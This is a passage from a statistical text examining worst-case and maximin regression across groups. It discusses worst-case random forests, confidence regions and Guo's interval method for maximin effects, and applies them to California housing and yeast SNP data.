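Freni and colleagues provide the most detailed tests of worst-case prediction, but they use random forests rather than linear models. A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees. Each tree divides the possible predictor values into regions and predicts one number in each region. They grow the trees in the standard way, then keep the regions and choose new numbers that minimize the largest error over the groups.

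For a single tree, this second step is a linear problem of the kind discussed so far, with one 0/1 predictor for each region. The results therefore show that the worst-case step can work with many predictors of this type, but not how well a linear model that uses the original predictors would do.

Their first simulation has three groups and one predictor spread evenly between −4 and 4. In each group, the relation is a line with a kink at zero. The slopes to the left and right of zero are (−0.5, 4), (3, 0.5) and (2.5, 1), and the noise variance is 0.25. They trained on 1,000 observations and repeated the experiment 20 times:

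| Forest | Largest error in any group | Pooled error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.88 | 12.82 | 0.08 |
| New numbers in the finished regions | 16.75 | 13.65 | 1.03 |
| New numbers in every region after each split | 16.54 | 13.75 | 38.56 |
| Standard trees with unequal weights | 20.90 | 13.50 | 0.70 |

Choosing new numbers in the finished regions cut the largest error by a third but raised the pooled error by 6.5%. Recomputing all the numbers after every split took almost 40 times as long, with little further gain. Freni and colleagues therefore used the faster version in their other tests.

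In this simulation, one can also calculate what linear models would do. A line with a kink at zero is a linear model with two predictors, one for the negative values and one for the positive values. With the true coefficients, the results are:

| Linear model | Left and right slopes | Largest error | Pooled error | Smallest explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | (1.67, 1.83) | 25.29 | 12.99 | 15.19 |
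| Worst-case error | (1.25, 2.25) | 16.58 | 13.92 | 8.33 |
| Maximin | (1.75, 1.75) | 27.25 | 13.03 | 16.33 |

The worst-case error model gains as much here as the forest did, but the maximin model has a higher largest error than pooled least squares. It improves on pooled least squares only in the measure it optimizes, the smallest explained variance, and only by 1.14. The reduction from 24.88 to 16.75 is therefore evidence for minimizing the largest error, not for maximin prediction.

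The next tests use five predictors and smooth, randomly generated relations, with 100 repetitions each. When the predictors had the same distribution in all groups, the worst-case forest and magging did about equally well, and both beat a standard forest and a neural network trained with group DRO. When the predictors' distributions differed, the worst-case forest's largest error was lower than any other method's for every number of groups from two to eight. Magging no longer consistently beat the standard forest, as expected from the proof.

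In a third test, all five groups were identical, and the worst-case forest performed as well as the standard forest. Magging did worse because each of its forests used only a fifth of the data. Linear models with few predictors should lose less from such splitting, since they need fewer observations than forests do.

All these simulations measure performance on new observations from the training groups. The mixture theorem justifies this if future data are mixtures of those groups, but the simulations can't show whether real future data meet that condition.

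The California housing study does test new groups. Freni and colleagues predicted house values in the state's 25 largest counties from 1990 census data. They divided the counties into five neighbouring sets, trained on four of the sets, and recorded the largest mean squared error in the five counties they had held out. The last three columns are forests trained by each of the worst-case criteria:

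| Held-out counties | Pooled linear regression | Standard forest | Largest error | Largest regret | Smallest explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.978 | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 | 2.295 |
| II | 0.605 | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 | 0.485 |
| III | 1.226 | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 | 1.683 |
| IV | 0.962 | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 | 1.004 |
| V | 0.714 | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 | 1.063 |

The forest that minimized the largest error beat the standard forest in four of the five sets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. The improvements were 7% in set I, 23% in set III, and about 3.5% in sets IV and V. In set II, it did 24% worse than the standard forest, and worse even than pooled linear regression. Freni and colleagues suggest that the counties in set II are relatively easy to predict, so a method that concentrates on the hardest counties helps little there.

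The worst-case forest beat the standard forest in 126 of 200 random sets of five test counties. The reported p-value of 0.0001 overstates the evidence because the 200 sets overlap heavily.

The forest that maximized the smallest explained variance did worse than the standard forest in four of the five sets. Freni and colleagues observe that its predictions shrink towards zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the table measures error rather than explained variance. Still, the standard forest would have served a user who cares about the largest error in a new county better in most cases.

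The study didn't test a worst-case linear model, so the table can't show whether one would have improved on pooled linear regression. The pooled model's error of 11.978 in set I does point to a danger for linear models in general. Their predictions can fall outside the range of the training outcomes, unlike those of a standard forest, which averages those outcomes. The error probably comes from unusual predictor values in the held-out counties. Choosing the coefficients by their worst case over the training groups doesn't protect against predictor values that none of those groups contained.

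## Whether the coefficients show effects common to all groups

Some researchers use the maximin model less for prediction than to find associations that hold in every group. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the maximin effect as the effect common to all groups, which ignores effects present in only some of them. Guo (2020) applies this reading to single coefficients in *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects*, a revised version of *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*. Guo takes a maximin coefficient significantly different from zero to indicate that the predictor's effect is positive in every group or negative in every group. This is correct when the model has one predictor but can be wrong when it has two or more.

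### What a non-zero coefficient implies

Because the maximin model m is a weighted average of the group vectors, each of its coefficients is the same weighted average of that predictor's coefficients in the groups:

m_j = w_1 b_1j + … + w_G b_Gj.

So m_j lies between the smallest and largest of the group coefficients it averages. If a predictor's coefficient is positive in every group, its maximin coefficient is also positive, and at least as large as the smallest of them. The same holds for negative coefficients with the signs reversed. If a predictor's coefficient is identical in all groups, its maximin coefficient has the same value.

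This is true of any weighted average of the group fits, including the equal average and the regret model. It is also true of pooled least squares if Σ is the same in every group, but not otherwise. Suppose two groups of equal size have coefficients (2, 0.1) and (0, 0.1). Both predictors have variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. The pooled coefficient of the second predictor is then −0.17, although its coefficient is 0.1 in both groups and magging would return 0.1.

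The converse fails. The second predictor in the two-group example has a coefficient of 1 in group 1 and −1 in group 2, but its maximin coefficient is −0.6. By itself, a negative maximin coefficient proves only that at least one group has a negative coefficient.

The maximin model can also include effects that are present in only one group. In the earlier example, each of G groups has a coefficient of 1 on a different predictor and 0 on the rest. The groups share no effect, but the maximin model gives each of those predictors a coefficient of 1/G.

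The groups do share a positive association between the outcome and the model's prediction as a whole, provided m isn't zero. By the minimum-norm inequality, the average product of the prediction Xm and the outcome is at least m′Σm in every group. For example, the prediction 1.2 × (first predictor) − 0.6 × (second predictor) is positively related to the outcome in both groups. With a single predictor, the prediction is a multiple of that predictor, which is why the reading works in that case.

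### How the other predictors affect a coefficient

The weights depend on whole group vectors and on Σ, so a predictor's maximin coefficient can change when nothing about its own effects has changed. The next table keeps the group vectors at (2, 1) and (1, −1) and varies only the correlation between the two predictors, each with variance 1:

| Correlation | Weight of group 1 | Maximin model |
|---|---|---|
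| 0.5 | 0.07 | (1.07, −0.86) |
| 0 | 0.20 | (1.20, −0.60) |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | (1.50, 0.00) |
| −0.8 | 1.00 | (2.00, 1.00) |

The second coefficient is negative, zero or positive depending on how the predictors are correlated. A strong negative correlation makes the two effects in group 1 largely cancel, so group 1 then has the weaker relation and gets all the weight.

The second maximin coefficient also depends on the first predictor's effects. With uncorrelated predictors, lowering group 1's first coefficient from 2 to 1 raises the second maximin coefficient from −0.6 to 0, and lowering it to 0.5 raises the second maximin coefficient to 0.18. A biologist who added or dropped one gene in the model could therefore reverse the sign of another gene's maximin effect, even if the other gene's effects in the groups stayed the same.

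The reading is exact in the special case where the predictors are uncorrelated and the coefficients can vary independently of one another, so that the set of possible vectors is a box. Each coefficient of the point closest to zero is then the value in its own range that is closest to zero, which is non-zero only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. The set is a box when the mixture weights may differ from predictor to predictor, as in the extension that gave (1, 0) in the two-group example. With few groups, the ordinary convex hull is seldom close to a box.

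An analyst can test directly whether an effect has the same sign in every group. To claim at the 5% level that the effect is positive in all groups, the analyst runs a one-sided 5% test in each group and requires every test to be significant. This needs no correction for the number of groups. If any group's true coefficient were zero or negative, that group's test would be significant at most 5% of the time, so all the tests would be significant together at most 5% of the time. However, the procedure has low power. With four independent groups and an 80% chance of a significant result in each, all four tests are significant only 41% of the time.

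Deborah Kim proposes two tests of the opposite null hypothesis, that the effects are all non-negative or all non-positive. Both work for any finite number of effects, even when their estimates are correlated. A significant result shows that the signs differ, but a non-significant one doesn't prove that they agree.

### Stable associations and causes

Even an effect that has the same sign in every group need not be causal. Carrying a cigarette lighter probably predicts lung cancer in every country, because smokers carry lighters, but taking the lighters away would not prevent any cancer. Or suppose that in every group an unmeasured variable U with variance 1 determines the outcome, and the predictor is U plus independent noise of variance 1. The regression slope is then 0.5 in every group, and so is the maximin coefficient, however many groups there are. But changing the predictor would not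 change the outcome.

A drug that helps patients in one group and harms those in another has a causal effect in both, but its maximin coefficient may well be zero because its coefficients in the two groups have opposite signs.

Guo claims that an association found in several populations is more likely to recur in a new one, not that it is causal. The claim is reasonable if whatever produces the association is also present in the new population. In the lighter example, the association would disappear in a country where people carried lighters mainly to light stoves.

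### A confidence region for large samples

The calculations so far use the true coefficients. To judge from data whether a maximin coefficient differs from zero, an analyst needs to know how far the magging estimate is likely to be from the true maximin model.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues answer this for known groups with n observations each, normal noise of equal variance, and predictors that have the same distribution everywhere. They fit each group by least squares and combine the fits by magging. As n grows, with the number of groups fixed, √n times the estimation error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and some covariance matrix W. One part of W comes from errors in the group coefficients, and the other from errors in Σ. The 95% confidence region contains every vector M for which

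(m̂ − M)′ W⁻¹ (m̂ − M) ≤ τ/n.

Here m̂ is the estimated model, and τ is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which is 5.99 for two predictors. The region is an ellipsoid around m̂ that covers all the coefficients jointly. The same normal limit gives an interval for a single coefficient, m̂_j ± 1.96√(W_jj/n).

The same method gives a standard error of about 0.054 for the second coefficient in the two-group example, if there are 400 observations from each group and the predictors are normally distributed. More than half of the variance comes from estimating Σ. If the estimate is −0.6, the interval runs from −0.71 to −0.49. The maximin effect is therefore significantly negative, although the predictor's true effects in the two groups are 1 and −1, and more data would only shorten the interval. The interval is correct about the maximin coefficient, but it does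 not show that the predictor has a negative effect in both groups.

The theorem has four conditions:

- Σ has full rank.
- Only one set of weights produces the maximin model.
- At least two groups have positive weight.
- Any group that lies exactly on the boundary of the half-space, where m′Σb_g = m′Σm, has positive weight.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues state that these conditions hold with probability one if the true group vectors are drawn from a continuous distribution. This claim is too strong, because one group can easily have all the weight, as group 2 does in the two-group example when the second predictor has a variance of 0.25. This is harmless if the group clearly has all the weight, since the ordinary interval from its own regression then applies. A more serious problem is that W must have an inverse, and it has none when zero is inside the hull. In that case, the estimated model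 is exactly zero in almost every large sample.

They tested the region in simulations with 1,000 runs each, using independent standard normal predictors and noise of variance 1. There were as many groups as predictors, each with a coefficient of 1 on its own predictor and 0 on the others, so all the conditions hold. The table gives the share of runs in which the nominal 95% region contained the true maximin model:

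| Predictors (and groups) | 100 observations per group | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The normal approximation needs many observations per predictor in every group. With a few predictors, 100 observations per group are nearly enough. With 80 predictors and 500 observations per group, the confidence region misses the true model half the time, even though the full data set has 40,000 observations. A small ridge penalty made it possible to fit more predictors than there were observations in a group, but coverage was then often far too low, for example 0.20 with 80 predictors and five observations per group.

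In two further simulations, the weights were not unique. In the first, all the groups had the same coefficients. In most settings with at least 100 observations per group, the region contained the true model in 99% or 100% of runs. It did so because it was very large, since the estimated variance grows when the group fits are close together. The exception was 80 predictors with 100 observations, where the region never contained the true model because magging was strongly biased towards zero. In the second simulation, the groups agreed on the first coefficient and differed randomly on the second, and coverage was again mostly above 95%. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the regions too conservative in such cases, but coverage was only 82% with three predictors and 500 observations.

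### Two reasons why the normal approximation fails

Guo traces the difficulty to the weights. With two groups, group 1's weight w is b2′Σb2 − b1′Σb2 divided by the squared distance between the group vectors, with the result limited to between 0 and 1. Both the division and the limits can cause problems.

The cut-off matters when the true weight is close to 0 or 1. In the two-group example, w is exactly 0 if the second predictor has a variance of 0.5. The formula then gives a negative number in about half of all large samples, and the cut-off raises it to 0. Positive estimates stay as they are, so the estimated weight is too high on average, by about 0.4 times the standard error of the weight before the cut-off. More data reduce the bias and the standard error at the same rate, so the bias never becomes negligible by comparison. The ordinary bootstrap, which refits the model to random resamples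 of the data, also fails in such cases.

The division makes the estimated weight unreliable when the two groups' coefficient vectors are nearly equal, because the squared distance between them is close to zero. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each group has 100 observations with noise of variance 1. The true distance is 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, but the difference between the two estimates of either coefficient has a standard error of 0.14. The estimated distance is therefore mostly noise, and the estimated weight could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

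Magging can be biased towards zero even when the groups are exactly identical, because it chooses the weights to make the predictions small. Guo considers identical groups less of a problem because any weighted average of unbiased fits is unbiased, but this is true only if the weights don't depend on the fits. If there is one predictor, the true slope is 1 in both groups and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, magging takes the smaller estimate, which averages 0.94. The bias towards zero that Rothenhäusler and colleagues found with 80 predictors has the same cause.

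### Intervals from many plausible weights

Guo's remedy is to try many weights that the data can't rule out and to combine the resulting intervals. As before, H is the matrix that magging uses to find the weights. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the chosen coefficient in each group, with its variance V_g, and estimate H, with the covariances of its entries.
2. Draw 500 random versions of H from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with slightly increased variances. Discard the few draws in which any entry is extremely far from its estimate.
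3. For each remaining version of H, find the weights that minimize w′Hw.
4. Treat those weights as if they were known. The interval is the weighted average of the group estimates, plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of Σ_g w_g²V_g.
5. Take the union of all the intervals.

When there are many predictors, step 1 uses lasso fits, whose coefficients are biased towards zero. Guo corrects both the group estimates and H for this bias. The remaining steps are fast because each draw requires solving a problem with only one unknown per group.

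Suppose that each group in the two-group example has 400 observations, the group estimates equal the true values, and the sampled weights for group 1 range from 0.1 to 0.3. For the second coefficient, a weight of 0.1 gives an interval from −0.93 to −0.67, and a weight of 0.3 gives an interval from −0.50 to −0.30. The union runs from −0.93 to −0.30, which is about three times as long as the interval from the normal approximation but still excludes zero. So the effect would be significant by this method too, even though the two groups have opposite effects.

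The method works because, with enough draws, at least one sampled set of weights is very likely to be almost exactly right. The interval built from those weights contains the true coefficient about 95% of the time, and the union contains that interval, so there is no need to identify the draw that produced it. Guo proves that coverage is at least 94% in the limit of large samples and unlimited draws, and that the interval's length shrinks like 1/√n if H is not close to singular. Coverage can be well above 94% because the union also includes intervals from wrong weights.

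The proof gives little support for using only 500 draws. Guo's bound on the error of the best draw shrinks like M^(−2/(G(G+1))), where M is the number of draws and G the number of groups. Halving the bound takes eight times as many draws with two groups, but 1,024 times as many with four. The proof also doesn't cover a singular H, which occurs when groups are identical or outnumber the predictors. The support for the default setting therefore comes from simulations.

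In Guo's main simulations, with four groups and 500 predictors, the method did well. Guo compared it with an interval based on the normal approximation, which had the advantage of using the estimator's actual standard deviation over 500 runs:

| Situation | Coverage: normal approximation | Coverage: Guo's method | Guo's length relative to the normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical groups | 93% | 99.6% | 1.8 |
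| Nearly identical groups (six settings) | 70–82% | 96–98% | 1.5–1.7 |
| True weight near a boundary (three settings) | 76–85% | 98–99% | 1.8–2.0 |
| Neither difficulty | 94% | 99% | 1.4 |

Coverage was too low here with the normal approximation, but mostly too high with the region of Rothenhäusler and colleagues when its conditions failed. The difference probably comes from the standard errors. Their region uses an estimated variance that becomes very large when groups nearly coincide. Guo's comparison interval uses the true spread of the estimates but doesn't correct for their bias.

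Intervals twice as long are a substantial drawback, and Guo offers a variant that shortens them. It chooses the weights that minimize w′Hw + δ(w_1² + … + w_G²), where the added ridge penalty makes the weights more equal. For two groups, this adds δ to the numerator of the weight formula and 2δ to the denominator, so the denominator can no longer be close to zero. In a simulation where two groups differed in only one of 500 coefficients, intervals with δ = 2 were about half as long as those without the penalty.

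The penalty changes the quantity being estimated. Guo proves that it lowers the smallest explained variance by at most (δ/2)(1 − 1/G). With δ = 1 in the two-group example, this bound is 0.25 and the actual fall is 0.21, from 1.80 to 1.59. The model becomes (1.29, −0.43), which is closer to the equal average. A large δ would give the equal average, so shortening the interval this way makes the model reflect the worst group less.

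To help decide whether a penalty is needed, Guo measures how much the sampled weights vary relative to the variation in H. In the simulations, this measure was above 1.5 when the groups were identical or nearly so and at most 0.03 otherwise. *MaximinInfer* (Wang and Guo, 2021) provides an R package for maximin inference with many predictors.

### The growth of yeast in different media

Guo applied the method to genetic data on 1,008 yeast strains, the offspring of a cross between a laboratory strain and a wine strain. The outcome was final colony size, scaled to have variance 1. The predictors were single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where the parents' DNA differs by one letter. The original researchers had selected 4,410 SNPs. Guo removed some so that no remaining pair had a correlation above 0.85 in absolute value, which left 513.

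The groups were four growth media: ethanol, lactose, 5-fluorouracil and xylose. Σ was the same in every group because the same strains grew in each medium. Tests for equal coefficients between pairs of media gave six p-values from 0.001 to 0.146, four of them below 0.05. To test the selection, Guo fitted seven other media separately and checked whether the SNPs selected from the four source media were also significant there.

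Controlling the expected share of false discoveries at 10%, Guo found significant maximin effects for four SNPs: 420, 423, 437 and 443. The same procedure on the pooled data from the four source media selected six. The table shows in how many media each SNP was significant on its own, including two that neither method selected:

| SNP | Source media (of 4) | Test media (of 7) | Selected by maximin | Selected by pooling |
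|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 4 | 7 | yes | yes |
| 423 | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 437 | 1 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 443 | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| 419 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 246 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 357 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 459 | 1 | 4 | no | no |
| 364 | 2 | 3 | no | no |

All four SNPs that the maximin method selected were significant in at least three test media, while three of the six that the pooled method selected were significant in none. This supports Guo's claim that maximin effects generalize better, although the counts are small. With a ridge penalty, the maximin method also selected SNPs 424 and 442, which were significant in two and three test media, respectively.

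The maximin method missed some SNPs that did just as well in the test media. SNP 459 was significant in four of them, more than 423 or 443. SNP 364 was significant in three, but Guo reports that it had opposite effects in different media, so a method for finding shared effects should leave it out. Counting significant results can't separate shared effects from opposite ones, because it ignores their signs. Comparing signs across the test media would have been a better check of whether the effects were shared.

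Guo's plots of the separate estimates show similar effects across the four source media for every SNP that the maximin method selected. These plots are better evidence of a shared sign than the maximin coefficients, but only SNP 420 was significant in each of the four media separately. The evidence for a shared effect is much weaker for SNP 437, which was significant only in xylose.

Using the same strains in every medium also raises two doubts. First, Guo's formula for the intervals assumes that the groups are independent, but a strain that grows unusually well in one medium, for reasons the 513 SNPs don't capture, may do so in others. If so, the intervals are probably too short. Second, the test media are new but the yeast population is the same, so we can't tell from this study whether the associations would hold in yeast with different ancestry.

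SNP 420, the one with an effect in all 11 media, lies in KRE33, a gene that yeast needs to survive even when every nutrient is available. Such a gene could plausibly affect growth in every medium. But roughly a fifth of yeast genes are essential in this sense, so the match could easily be a coincidence. Offspring of a cross also inherit DNA in long stretches, so SNP 420's coefficient may reflect a neighbouring difference that Guo's screening removed. Because each strain inherits its stretches at random from the two parents, something in that region probably does affect growth. A biologist would have to change KRE33 alone and measure the colonies again to find out whether that gene is responsible.
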